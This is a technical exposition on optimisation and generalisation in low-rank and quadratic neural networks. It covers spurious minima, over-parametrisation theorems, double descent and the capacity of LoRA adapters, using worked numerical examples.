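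The origin is only a saddle point, because the loss falls in the direction (1, 1) and rises in the direction (1, −1). The more serious obstacle is a spurious local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss although a better fit exists elsewhere. A quadratic network with a single hidden unit and three samples already has one. Let the inputs be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), each with the label 1. The weights w = (1, 1) fit all three labels exactly. The weights w = (1, −1) give the outputs 1, 1 and 0. If we change them by a small amount (a, b), the sum of squared errors changes by about

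4a² + 4b² − (a+b)²/2,

which is always positive. The third output grows only as the square of the change, so the gain there is smaller than the damage to the other two. Gradient descent that starts near (1, −1) therefore ends there, with a total squared error of 1.

### How extra width removes the traps

Adding a second hidden unit with zero weights to this network leaves all its outputs unchanged. If the second unit's weights then change to ε(1, 1), all three outputs rise by ε². The third squared error falls by about 2ε², while the first two grow by only ε⁴ each, so the local minimum has become a saddle point.

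Du and Lee (2018) proved this effect in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, building on a 2014 result by Haeffele and co-authors. The loss is ℓ(S), where ℓ is convex, and G is the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to S. For the squared loss, G is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices A_i, with weights proportional to the errors. Suppose that W is a local minimum.

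1. The gradient with respect to W is 2WG, so WG = 0. It follows that ⟨G, S⟩ = 0.
2. Suppose that the rows of W are linearly dependent. Then some unit vector a satisfies aᵀW = 0, and changing W to W + εavᵀ changes S to exactly S + ε²vvᵀ, for any vector v. To leading order, the loss changes by ε²vᵀGv.
3. Because W is a local minimum, vᵀGv cannot be negative for any v. So G is PSD.
4. A convex function lies above its tangents, so every PSD matrix S′ satisfies ℓ(S′) ≥ ℓ(S) + ⟨G, S′ − S⟩ = ℓ(S) + ⟨G, S′⟩. The last term is not negative, since both matrices are PSD. No PSD matrix of any rank fits better than S.
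5. If the width m exceeds d, the rows of W are always dependent. If m = d and the rows are independent, W is invertible, so WG = 0 gives G = 0, and S is again a global minimum.

A network of width d or more has no spurious local minima, for any inputs and labels. The proof also shows that at every stationary point that isn't a global minimum, the loss curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent with a random start and small steps almost never converges to such a point. The theorem also covers weight decay, because the penalty is linear in S. It doesn't guarantee zero loss, because gradient descent reaches the best PSD fit, which has positive loss past the interpolation threshold.

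Du and Lee's second condition replaces the input dimension by the number of samples:

m(m+1)/2 > n.

Only step 5 has to change. A local minimum could still be spurious if the m rows of W were independent. Then WG = 0 would give G at least m zero eigenvalues. Symmetric matrices with that many zero eigenvalues form a set whose dimension is m(m+1)/2 less than that of the space of all symmetric matrices, and G has only n adjustable coefficients, one for each sample. If m(m+1)/2 > n, G can therefore have m zero eigenvalues only by coincidence. To rule this out, Du and Lee add a tiny random term ⟨C, S⟩ to the loss, where C is PSD with norm at most δ. With probability one, the altered loss has no spurious local minima.

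However, the training loss then reaches almost zero instead of zero. If weights W* fit the labels exactly, the loss at the new minimum is at most δ‖W*‖². Near the interpolation threshold for random labels, the weights that fit exactly become very large, so δ must be very small to keep this bound near zero.

The alteration is unnecessary if the A_i are random Gaussian matrices and training uses no weight decay, because the randomness of a single A_i rules out the coincidence by the same dimension count. Every local minimum with independent rows is then an exact fit. A quadratic network's measurement matrices x_i x_iᵀ are less random, so the argument does not carry over automatically.

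For d = 100 and 1,000 samples, the condition requires a width of 45 instead of 100. A network of that width has 4,500 weights, so it is still far wider than one would expect from counting degrees of freedom.

### Output weights of either sign

The networks above fix every output weight at 1. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, also train the output weights α_k, which can be negative. The network computes Σ α_k(w_k·x)² and, at width d or more, can represent every symmetric matrix. They prove that at these widths the loss has no spurious valleys, meaning that from almost any weights, a path leads to the lowest loss without the loss increasing along the way. Earlier work needed a width of d(d+1)/2, which is 5,050 for d = 100.

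The proof starts with the straight line from the current matrix to the best one, along which the loss decreases if it is convex in the matrix. The harder step is to find a continuous path in the weights that produces this line, and one exists if no matrix on the line has two equal eigenvalues. A 2×2 symmetric matrix has equal eigenvalues only when its diagonal entries are equal and its off-diagonal entry is zero. These two conditions define a line in the three-dimensional space of such matrices, and a second, randomly placed line almost never meets it. For larger matrices, too, a randomly placed line almost never contains a matrix with equal eigenvalues.

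A loss without spurious valleys can still have spurious local minima. Suppose that every label is positive, all the w_k are zero and all the α_k are negative. A small change to the weights cannot make any output positive, so it cannot lower the loss, and this point is a local minimum at any width. The output weights can change sign without affecting the loss while the w_k are zero, and the loss can then go down. But gradient descent started at this point stays there, because the gradient is zero.

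Arjevani and colleagues show that some training runs fail this way. In gradient flow, α_k² − ½‖w_k‖² stays constant for each unit. If it is positive at the start, α_k never crosses zero. A network whose output weights all start positive and large enough will therefore never output a negative number, even though some weights would fit negative labels. With random signs, the probability that all m output weights start positive is 2⁻ᵐ, so this failure almost never happens in a wide network.

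### Narrower networks

Arjevani and colleagues prove that, below width d, some convex loss always has spurious local minima and valleys. They choose the loss in their construction, so it doesn't follow that the squared loss on typical data has them. But for networks with signed output weights, even the squared distance to a target matrix can have spurious local minima. Suppose a single unit approximates a matrix with eigenvalues 3 and −2. It can match the first eigenvalue, with a squared error of 4, or the second, with a squared error of 9. Both are local minima, because any path from one to the other has to pass through the zero matrix, where the error is 13. More data would not remove the worse minimum, since this loss already compares the two matrices directly.

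A network with positive output weights can't get stuck like this, because for any symmetric matrix A, the loss ‖WᵀW − A‖² has no spurious local minima at any width. Spurious minima in narrow positive networks, such as the one with three samples, come from the particular finite set of measurements.

The input distribution also matters. Arjevani and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, finding the best rank-one approximation of a symmetric d×d matrix typically has d stationary points when the loss is the average squared error over random inputs. For some non-Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates, the problem has (3^d − 1)/2 stationary points for a set of targets with positive volume. For d = 10, that is 29,524 instead of 10. Most stationary points need not be local minima, but a proof that relies on listing them for Gaussian inputs won't extend to other data.

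Narrow networks do have guarantees if a low-rank rule produced the labels without noise and there are plenty of samples. The usual condition is that the measurements nearly preserve the length of every matrix of rank at most 2r:

(1 − δ)‖M‖² ≤ Σ_i ⟨A_i, M⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖M‖².

If δ < 1/5, the loss of a width-r model has no spurious local minima. Random measurements achieve a given δ once n is at least a constant times dr/δ². Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *How Many Samples is a Good Initial Point Worth*, calculated how far a good starting point relaxes the requirement. For each W, they found the smallest δ at which some set of measurements could make W a stationary point. This δ is lowest for matrices whose columns are nearly perpendicular to the rule's. Starting close enough to the rule avoids these matrices, which can reduce the number of samples the guarantee requires by a factor of up to 25.

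These theorems don't help with arbitrary labels. Two different exact fits of rank r would differ by a matrix of rank at most 2r whose measurements are all zero, and the condition above rules out such a matrix. So the condition can hold only if the rule is the only exact fit of that rank.

In the opposite case, with many exact fits, stationary points can trap training at an exact fit whose weights are larger than necessary. *Over-Parametrized Matrix Factorization in the Presence of Spurious Stationary Points* (Eftekhari, 2021) looks for the exact fit with the smallest weights. In an example with d = 2, two labels and width 2, gradient flow stopped at an exact fit with a squared norm of 4.22, while the smallest possible value was 0.24. Because the training loss at this trap is zero, it doesn't move the interpolation threshold, but it affects which interpolating model training finds, and so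 perhaps the test error.

### A critical width for gradient flow

Martin and colleagues predict that much narrower networks train as well as wide ones. They find that, with weight decay, the trained matrix of a network of width m is a noisy copy of the rule's matrix with a constant q subtracted from every eigenvalue and only the m largest positive eigenvalues kept. The limit on the width stops having an effect at the critical width κ_min·d, which is the number of eigenvalues of the noisy copy above q. From that width on, gradient flow reaches the same matrix as in a network of width d or more, which is the best PSD matrix for the penalised loss.

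Stronger weight decay raises q and lowers the critical width, and label noise tends to raise the critical width. For a noiseless rule of width 0.3d and vanishing weight decay, their formula gives a critical width of about 0.54d at the recovery threshold.

Networks above the critical width converge at the 1/t³ rate mentioned earlier, and narrower ones at the 1/t rate. Both rates come from the simplified training dynamics, known as the Oja flow:

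dW/dt = W(A − WᵀW),

where A is the shifted noisy copy. Suppose first that the network is wide enough. Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue x, the trained eigenvalue z follows dz/dt = 2(x − z)z. For x = 0 the solution decays as 1/(2t), much more slowly than an exponential. After time t, the eigenvalues within about 1/t of zero have not yet settled. They are a fraction of order 1/t of all eigenvalues, and each is wrong by about 1/t, so the average squared error is of order 1/t · 1/t² = 1/t³.

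A network that is too narrow must also separate the positive eigenvalues above a cut-off ω from those below it. Two directions whose eigenvalues differ by g separate at a rate of about e^(−gt), so after time t the directions with eigenvalues within 1/t of ω are still mixed. These directions again make up a fraction of order 1/t, but each now has an error of about ω, so the average squared error is of order ω²/t.

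Chi and colleagues give a general rule, which both cases break. If the curvature of the loss near a minimum lies between α and β in every direction, each step of gradient descent with step size 1/β multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 1 − α/β. In the Oja flow, the smallest curvature depends on the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, which shrink as d grows, so the exponential rate shrinks too.

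These rates describe how fast training approaches its final matrix, and the training loss may fall at a different rate. Below the interpolation threshold, the last stage of training in Martin and colleagues' equations has a timescale proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay strength. During this stage the network presumably moves among matrices that already fit the data almost exactly, towards the one with the smallest trace.

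Martin and colleagues prove the two rates for the Oja flow and show that it converges to the best rank-m PSD approximation from almost every initialization. The trained network provably converges to the global minimum when its width is at least d. At smaller widths, approximating the network's training by the Oja flow relies on the steady-state assumption that the early steps no longer affect late training.

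Much of the argument depends on that assumption, because the Oja flow minimises ‖WᵀW − A‖², a loss without spurious local minima at any width. Accepting the reduction therefore already rules out training getting stuck in one. Martin and colleagues also give a second argument, adding random noise to the training dynamics and then letting it shrink to zero. The dynamics then concentrate on global minimisers and give the same equations, but this calculation uses similar assumptions about late training.

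The simulations are the better evidence. With d = 100, no label noise, a rule of width 0.3d and a network of width 0.35d, the network was narrower than its critical width at most of the sample sizes tested. The final training loss, the test error and the eigenvalues of the trained matrix all agreed closely with the theory. In separate simulations of the Oja flow with a random matrix A, the distance to the limit followed both power laws, including the constants, until finite size or numerical precision interfered. None of these simulations tested narrow networks on very noisy labels, where the predicted interpolation threshold must be wrong because it exceeds the degrees of freedom.

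### The jamming analogy

In papers from 2018 to 2020, Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and co-authors drew on physics to explain where training gets stuck, comparing fitting a dataset to packing particles. At low density, particles fit without overlapping. Above a critical density they can't, and the packing becomes rigid, or jams. In the analogy, each training sample is a constraint, and a sample that misses its margin corresponds to an overlap. They trained fully connected networks with a squared hinge loss and found a sharp transition, at which the number of samples that miss their margin jumps from zero to a finite fraction of the number of weights.

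In their explanation, each violated sample at a minimum with positive loss contributes at most one direction in which the loss curves upwards. The network's nonlinearity contributes directions in which the loss curves downwards, and they assumed that the number of these is proportional to the number of weights. A stable minimum needs at least as many upward directions as downward ones. If the network has too many weights for its number of samples, a minimum with positive loss cannot be stable, and training should reach zero loss.

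For a quadratic network with the squared loss, we can do this count exactly. Each negative eigenvalue of G gives m downward directions, one for each hidden unit, and the n samples give at most n upward directions. If m > n, G therefore has no negative eigenvalues at a local minimum, so every local minimum is global. This result is correct but much weaker than Du and Lee's, which needs a width of only about √(2n). The count does not use the form that G must have at a stationary point.

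Researchers now mostly call the same transition the interpolation threshold or double descent. In 2019 several groups proved that gradient descent on sufficiently wide deep networks reaches a global minimum in polynomial time. Martin and colleagues point out that most such convergence results let the width grow while the input dimension stays fixed. Others have found spurious local minima in small ReLU networks, so a convergence guarantee needs some condition on the width.

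### Three thresholds

For a centred quadratic network with random labels, the table compares the width at which a fit becomes possible with two widths at which training should find one. All widths are fractions of d. The first comes from the degrees of freedom. The second is the rank of the exact fit with the smallest trace, calculated from Martin and colleagues' formula for κ_min with vanishing weight decay. The third is the width given by Du and Lee's condition.

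| n/d² | No exact fit below | Gradient flow predicted to succeed from | No spurious minima, by theorem, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

For d = 100 and n = 1,000, these are widths of 11, 26 and 45. An exact fit exists at width 26, since the exact fit with the smallest trace has about that rank. Between 11 and 26, it is unclear whether one exists. Between 26 and 45, an exact fit exists and the steady-state theory predicts that training finds it, but no proof rules out spurious minima.

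These widths do not indicate how long training takes. Du and Lee's theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many steps, and in 2017 Du, Lee and four co-authors showed that gradient descent can take exponential time to escape saddle points. A measured threshold therefore also depends on the optimiser and the length of the run. If a network of width 45 with 1,000 random labels stops at a clearly positive loss, the theorem makes slow convergence the likely cause, and a longer run or a better optimiser should fix it. At width 20, the same result could also mean that training reached a spurious minimum or that no exact fit exists.

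## Test error at the threshold and double descent

A model that can only just interpolate noisy labels usually predicts new samples worse than a smaller or larger model. Physicists described this peak in test error in simple neural networks in the 1990s. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors plotted test error against the number of parameters for neural networks, decision trees and linear regression, and coined the term double descent. Later that year Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors reported the same peaks in deep networks. They found them both when they enlarged the model at a fixed sample size and when they added samples to a fixed model, so more data sometimes made the predictions worse.

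### How linear regression amplifies noise

Suppose each input x is a standard Gaussian vector with p entries, and its label is x·β plus noise of variance σ². The excess test error is the mean squared error on new samples minus the unavoidable σ², and it equals the squared distance between the fitted weights and β.

The singular values s_r of the data matrix X determine how far the noise moves the fitted weights. X stretches some direction of weight space by the factor s_r, and the fit has to divide by s_r to undo the stretching. It divides the noise by s_r too, so on average the noise adds

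σ² Σ_r 1/s_r²

to the test error, summed over the non-zero singular values. A single small s_r can dominate this sum. In large problems the smallest one is about |√n − √p|, except near n = p, where it is of order 1/√p. For p = 100 it is about 5 at n = 25 and 10 at n = 400, but typically around 0.1 at n = 100.

We can calculate the average of the sum exactly. For n ≤ p it equals Σ_i 1/h_i², where h_i is the distance from sample i to the space that the other samples span. Since h_i² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian numbers, the average of 1/h_i² is 1/(p − n − 1). For n > p the same argument works with the columns of X in place of its rows. The noise therefore contributes

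σ² n/(p − n − 1) for n < p − 1, and σ² p/(n − p − 1) for n > p + 1.

At n = p, each h_i is the absolute value of a single Gaussian random number, because the other p − 1 samples span all but one direction, leaving one for sample i to supply. This value is very close to zero often enough to make the average error over datasets infinite, although the error is finite for any particular dataset.

With fewer samples than features, the minimum-norm fit has a second source of error. It keeps only the part of β that lies in the span of the inputs, which on average has a fraction n/p of β's squared length. Losing the rest adds an average of ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) to the test error. The table gives the excess test error for p = 100 and ‖β‖² = 5.

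| Samples n | Noise variance 1 | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 98 | 98 | 0.1 |
| 102 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 11 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0 |

The first descent in test error, from 5 to 3.5, requires ‖β‖² to exceed the noise variance. If the noise variance is larger, the error rises from the first sample until n reaches p.

### Three conditions for a peak

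In their tutorial on ICLR Blogposts, Schaeffer and co-authors split the error into one term for each singular value. Each term is a product of three factors, and the test error explodes when all three are large for the same direction:

- The training inputs vary only slightly in that direction, so 1/s_r is large.
- The new sample varies a lot in that direction.
- The errors that even the best linear model makes on the training labels line up with that direction.

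They tested this by removing one factor at a time, on synthetic data and on three public datasets (California house prices, diabetes progression and life expectancy). They discarded the small singular values, projected the test inputs onto the directions that the training inputs cover, or replaced the labels with the outputs of the best linear model. Each change removed the peak on every dataset.

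The last factor can arise without random noise. If a linear model is trained on exact labels from a nonlinear rule, the part of the rule that it cannot represent acts like noise. The same happens when a low-rank model is too narrow to represent the rule.

Discarding small singular values is a crude form of regularisation. Weight decay does the same more smoothly, because it replaces 1/s_r with s_r/(s_r² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ).

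### The cusp in quadratic networks

Erba and colleagues calculated the test error of wide quadratic networks learning a rule of width 0.2d with noise of variance 0.5. As they reduced the weight decay, a cusp appeared in the test error at the sample size where the training loss without weight decay first rises above zero.

The error at a cusp is finite, but the average error at the threshold is infinite in linear regression and in wide quadratic networks with purely random labels. When the labels follow a rule, the error stays finite. If it were very large, the rule would be negligible by comparison, and the network could fit only about d²/4 labels because of positivity, fewer than there are at the threshold.

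The next table shows what happens as weight decay goes to zero. In the middle column, the noise variance is half the variance of the noise-free labels, so the threshold is 0.345.

| n/d² | Rule S* = I plus noise: excess error, as a multiple of the error from always predicting zero | Random labels: excess error, as a multiple of the label variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
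| 0.25 | 1.06 | infinite |
| 0.30 | 1.24 | 5.0 |
| 0.34 | 1.97 | 2.8 |
| 0.345 | 2.79 | 2.6 |
| 0.40 | 1.84 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 1.18 | 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The middle curve becomes vertical just below its threshold. Between 0.34 and 0.345, adding little more than 1% more data raises the error by about 40%. Beyond the threshold, the error falls at a finite rate. There is hardly any first descent, because S* = I uses all d directions and little can be learned about it from a few samples. A narrow rule, which uses few directions, can be learned from far fewer samples, so the error can fall before it rises.

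### Gradient descent reproduces the peak

Erba and colleagues' calculation concerns the best possible weights, but the peak also appears when Martin and colleagues train networks by gradient descent. They plotted the test error against n/d² for several noise levels and weight decay strengths, averaging over 10 runs, and the simulated errors lie almost exactly on the predicted curves. At high noise levels, the test error peaks near the threshold predicted for vanishing weight decay, and stronger weight decay lowers the peak. At low noise levels, there is no peak. Martin and colleagues could not say exactly how much noise is needed for a peak, but they suspect that the amount depends on the weight decay.

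Without weight decay, the size of the initial weights affects the test error only when n is below the threshold. In Martin and colleagues' experiments, the three sizes that gave the same training loss led to three different test errors below the threshold and the same test error above it. This is expected if many exact fits exist below the threshold and a single best fit exists above it.

Part of the error at the peak develops late in training. Martin and colleagues tracked the test error during training for a network of width 0.4d and a rule of width 0.3d. In many runs the error fell and then rose, and the rise was larger with larger samples. Stopping at the lowest point would have given better predictions, but finding that point requires held-out data.

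### The peak as width changes

Girardin and colleagues follow the peak along the other axis by fixing the number of samples and varying the width m. Their rule is closer to real data because its eigenvalues follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−γ) for some γ > 1/2. This means a few directions matter much more than the many others.

For sample sizes between d and d², noisy labels and weak weight decay, the test error passes through these stages as the network gets wider:

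| Width m | What happens | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) | Each new unit learns another direction of the rule | Falls as m^(1−2γ) |
| From there to about n/d | New units fit noise | Rises in proportion to md/n |
| About n/d | Interpolation peak | Grows as weight decay shrinks |
| From n/d to about n^(3/5)/d^(1/5) | The network fits every label with ever smaller spurious eigenvalues | Falls in proportion to n/(md) |
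| Beyond | The width limit has no effect | Constant |

For d = 400, n = 8,000 and γ = 1.25, ignoring constant factors, the error is lowest at a width of about 3, peaks between 10 and 20, and stops changing at about 66. The second descent does not always bring the error as low as the first. In this example, the scaling laws give an error of order 0.17 at the best narrow width and 0.30 on the wide plateau.

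In the second stage, noise adds twice as much error as a parameter count suggests. A linear regression with md features would have an excess squared error of about md/n times the noise variance, while the quadratic network has 2md/n times the noise variance. The network keeps the m directions in which the noise happens to be largest, so each adds more error than an average direction would. This selection also makes the effective degrees of freedom of a low-rank fit exceed its dimension.

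The height of the peak grows as λ^(−2/3) as the weight decay λ shrinks, so a penalty 1,000 times weaker makes the peak 100 times higher. The height approaches no finite limit, unlike in the table for S* = I. The rule has too few strong directions to suppress the noise in the other fitted directions, and the peak behaves almost as if the labels were random.

Girardin and colleagues treat these laws as predictions, not theorems. Their simulations at d = 400 agree well with the predicted test error.

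### When there is no peak

Without label noise, the scaling laws for the same rule have no peak. The error falls with width until m is about n/d and then stays constant, so a wide network with little weight decay is always a good choice.

With noise, well-chosen weight decay removes the peak in test error. In Girardin and colleagues' units, the best penalty is proportional to √n/d. A penalty of that strength suppresses the spurious eigenvalues that would otherwise fit the noise, and the test error never rises as the width grows.

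Limiting the width also works. If m stays near (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), where the noise-fitting stage begins, the error falls with n at the rate of the best possible estimator, with no peak. The width then acts as a regulariser by limiting how many directions the network can learn, and the network learns the strongest ones first. Training a network of full width and then truncating it to the same width, keeping only its largest eigenvalues, gives the same rate. This takes a single training run on a problem without spurious minima, whereas tuning the width or the weight decay takes several runs.

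The best width is sometimes large. With fewer samples, the errors at the narrow optimum and on the wide plateau shrink at the same rate, so which is lower depends on the constants. When Girardin and colleagues reduced the label noise in a numerical example with d = 400 and γ = 0.6, the best width jumped from the narrow optimum to the start of the plateau.

### Peaks away from the threshold

The test error does not always peak at the interpolation threshold. Rishi Sonthalia and co-authors gave a counterexample in 2023 in which the noise is in the inputs instead of the labels. Their linear model learns to remove this noise, and the clean inputs all lie on a single line in a high-dimensional space. With a ridge penalty, which is weight decay for linear models, the test error peaks in the underparameterised region, where no exact fit exists. Changing the strength of the penalty moves the peak.

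Narrow quadratic networks may be another exception. The theory of Girardin and colleagues puts the test error peak at n = 2md for m much smaller than d, and they describe the training set as exactly fittable below it. But noisy labels can be fitted exactly only up to about n = md. The value 2md is twice that limit, as is Martin and colleagues' threshold formula for very narrow networks. In the example with d = 400 and 8,000 samples, the predicted peak is at width 10, while an exact fit needs a width of at least 21.

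Either the peak lies where the training loss is already positive, or its predicted position is wrong. Girardin and colleagues derived a stability condition for their calculation. In this part of the diagram, the condition holds only if n is much larger than d² log d. The peak occurs at a far smaller n, so the condition fails there, although they doubt that it means much outside the regime n ∝ d². The proportionality between the peak's position and md is safer than the factor of 2, since both candidate positions scale with md.

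### Parameters on the wrong axis

Under the usual trade-off, test error falls and then rises as a model becomes more complex. In double descent it falls again, which suggests that the trade-off fails for large models. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. They repeated Belkin and co-authors' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits.

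The tree experiment shows the problem most clearly. A single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training samples, so to keep adding parameters, Belkin and co-authors switched from growing one tree to averaging many full-grown trees. The test error began to fall a second time exactly at the switch. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the error followed an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped curve, and adding trees never increased it. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

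Curth and colleagues found two ways to add parameters in linear regression. Once p exceeds n, the minimum-norm fit is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit on the n principal components of the data. Additional raw features change these components, usually for the better, but do not increase the number of fitted coefficients. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of components and the number of surplus features separately, each produced an ordinary test-error curve. Alternating between the two produced several peaks, and a second descent appeared even in models that never interpolate.

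They then proposed the effective number of parameters as a better horizontal axis. In all these methods a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ s_i y_i, and the effective number of parameters is n times the average of Σ s_i² over new inputs. The test errors fall on U-shaped curves when plotted against this number.

For Gaussian inputs and n = 100, the variance formulas above give an effective number of about 102 for 50 features, 1,000 for 90, 101 for 200 and 11 for 1,000 features. The largest of these four models is the simplest by this measure. But if the weights s_i do not depend on the labels, σ² Σ s_i² is the variance of the prediction. The new axis then sorts models by their variance, which makes the rise in error at its far end less surprising. The measure describes the peak accurately but does not predict where it will occur, because one has to fit the model to compute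 it.

The objection also doesn't apply to the peaks in test error that appear when the sample size n grows and the model stays the same, because these peaks don't depend on how parameters are counted.

### A test on low-rank models

Curth and colleagues deliberately left neural networks out of their analysis. Quadratic networks are a good test of their objection because the raw parameter count md keeps growing after the degrees of freedom stop at d(d+1)/2. If miscounting parameters caused the second descent, the descent should occur where the two counts diverge.

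Take d = 400 and n = 8,000 again. The positions of the peak and the plateau are rough, as before.

| Width | Raw parameters | Degrees of freedom | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,955 | Near the peak |
| 66 | 26,400 | 24,255 | Start of the plateau |
| 400 | 160,000 | 80,200 | Plateau |
| 4,000 | 1,600,000 | 80,200 | Plateau |

The second descent occurs between widths of about 10 and 66, where the raw count exceeds the degrees of freedom by less than 10%, so replacing one count with the other would hardly change the plot there. From width 400 on, all additional parameters are redundant, and the test error is constant if one adjusts the weight decay to the width. Redundant parameters therefore explain why the curve flattens but not why it falls.

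Past the threshold, the network already fits all n labels. Extra width enlarges the set of exact fits, and weight decay selects one with smaller spurious eigenvalues. Surplus features in linear regression similarly improve the fit without adding coefficients. New random features can keep improving the basis, but new hidden units have no effect once the width exceeds the rank of the best solution. This plateau starts at width 66, so most of the 80,200 degrees of freedom do not affect the test error.

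### From storing data points to storing features

Tom Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic found double descent in 2023 in a low-rank model with no label noise at all. Their toy model receives an input with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It compresses the input into a small hidden layer and reconstructs it as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix WᵀW is PSD and its rank is at most the number of hidden units, as in a quadratic network, and the label of each input is the input itself.

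With few training examples, the hidden layer gives each example its own direction, and the directions of the individual features look disordered. With many examples, it gives the features separate directions instead. The test error peaks in between, where the model represents neither the examples nor the features well.

A linear map of rank m can reproduce only m arbitrary inputs exactly. The toy model can store more because ReLU removes the small negative outputs that arise when stored directions overlap.

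Henighan and colleagues attributed the peak to the lossy compression, which acts like noise. This matches the third condition from linear regression, since the model cannot reconstruct every input and therefore makes errors even on exact labels. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial also draws a parallel for the two kinds of storage. With n < p, the fitted weights are

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

a combination of the training inputs that depends on how similar the samples are to each other. With n > p they are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which depends on how the features vary together. The two matrices XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the smallest of these comes closest to zero at n = p.

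In linear regression, storing data points does not by itself mean poor predictions. A minimum-norm fit is built entirely from its training examples, but it can still predict well when p is much larger than n and the inputs vary mostly in a few directions. It is uncertain how far this applies to the toy model, because its reconstruction is nonlinear and its hidden directions change during training, while linear regression has fixed features.

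## LoRA adapters and trained networks

LoRA adapters are used far more in practice than quadratic networks. An adapter for one matrix has r(d+k−r) degrees of freedom, like any d×k matrix of rank r. Whether this number limits what the adapter can fit depends on how much of matrix sensing theory still holds inside a language model.

### Steele's theorem and its premises

Steele considers n inputs in general position and a rank-r update BA of a d×k weight matrix. Once n > r(d+k−r), the theorem holds that some labels are out of reach for every such update. The proof has three steps:

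1. The updates form a set of dimension r(d+k−r).
2. Each sample imposes at least one condition on the update, and arbitrary labels make these conditions independent.
3. More than r(d+k−r) independent conditions cannot all hold for every choice of labels.

The last step treats the conditions as if they were linear equations. For real-valued labels, the covering argument from the section on counting avoids this assumption and gives the stronger result that almost no label vector can be fitted exactly. It also applies when nonlinear layers follow the update.

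Assuming one condition per sample gives an upper limit on the number of samples that can be fitted exactly, because extra conditions only lower the threshold. If each label is a whole vector that the adapted matrix must output, a rank-r update can fit only about r samples. In a language model, the sample size n has to be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), since the model predicts every token of a training text from the ones before it.

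The covering argument also applies to several adapted matrices, using the sum of their degrees of freedom.

Classification is the weak point. Steele defines memorisation as zero training loss, but the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so by that definition no classifier trained with it memorises even one sample. If memorisation means choosing the right class every time, a model can fit more samples than it has degrees of freedom. Take a rank-one 2×2 matrix M, which has three, and let the labels be the signs of

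M₁₁ + M₂₂, M₁₁ − M₂₂, M₁₂ + M₂₁ and M₁₂ − M₂₁.

If these four numbers are s₁ to s₄, the determinant of M is (s₁² − s₂² − s₃² + s₄²)/4, which is zero whenever every s is +1 or −1. So each of the 16 possible labellings of the four samples has a rank-one matrix that fits it. With other nonlinear outputs the excess can be unlimited, as in the sin(θx) example.

The bound can also be far too loose. Suppose the adapted matrix is the last layer and its outputs are the class scores. Any k+1 inputs in k dimensions satisfy a nontrivial linear relation Σ a_i x_i = 0. If the samples with positive a_i are labelled class 1 and the others class 2, the difference between the two scores cannot be positive on the first group and negative on the second, because it is linear in x. For k = 768, any 769 samples therefore have a labelling that the layer cannot fit at any rank, even with full fine-tuning of that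 layer. Steele's remark that full fine-tuning can memorise on the order of dk samples doesn't hold in this case.

For classification, the theorem only guarantees that *some* labelling is impossible to fit. A linear classifier with d weights cannot fit every labelling of d+1 samples, but it fits most random labellings of up to nearly 2d samples. Steele makes this point in two remarks and recommends reading the bound qualitatively in this setting.

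### A rank-8 adapter on a small language model

For d = k = 768 and r = 8, each adapted matrix has 8·(768+768−8) = 12,224 degrees of freedom, 64 fewer than the number of trainable entries. Steele's language experiments use DistilBERT, a small language model with six layers. They adapt the query and value matrices in each layer, which help determine how much each token influences the others, for a total of 12 adapted matrices.

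One of the datasets, AG News, has 120,000 news items in its training set, each labelled with one of four topics. The table compares that number with the adapter's total. A newly trained classification head would increase the adapter's total.

| Rank | Degrees of freedom per matrix | Total for 12 matrices | AG News labels per degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,068 | 36,816 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 6,128 | 73,536 | 1.6 |
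| 8 | 12,224 | 146,688 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 24,320 | 291,840 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 94,208 | 1,130,496 | 0.1 |

The 12 matrices together have enough degrees of freedom for the 120,000 labels at rank 7 or higher, although a single matrix at rank 8 has far too few.

At the same rank, adapters for larger models have more parameters. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), a rank-1 adapter on all weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Fine-tuning on 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would give 5 million targets, which is more than the number of parameters at rank 1 but fewer than the roughly 6 million at rank 2.

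### What Steele's experiments vary

Steele trained adapters of rank 2 to 64 on AG News for 50 epochs, after replacing 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels with wrong ones. With clean labels, every rank reached more than 99% training accuracy. With noisy labels, ranks 2 and 4 stayed below 100%, while ranks 32 and 64 came close to 100% even at 40% noise.

The count predicts this direction, but Steele never varies n across the predicted threshold. Changing the rank alone doesn't separate capacity from training speed, because higher ranks also learn faster. The learning rate was 2×10⁻⁵, a common value for full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, so the low-rank adapters may not have finished training.

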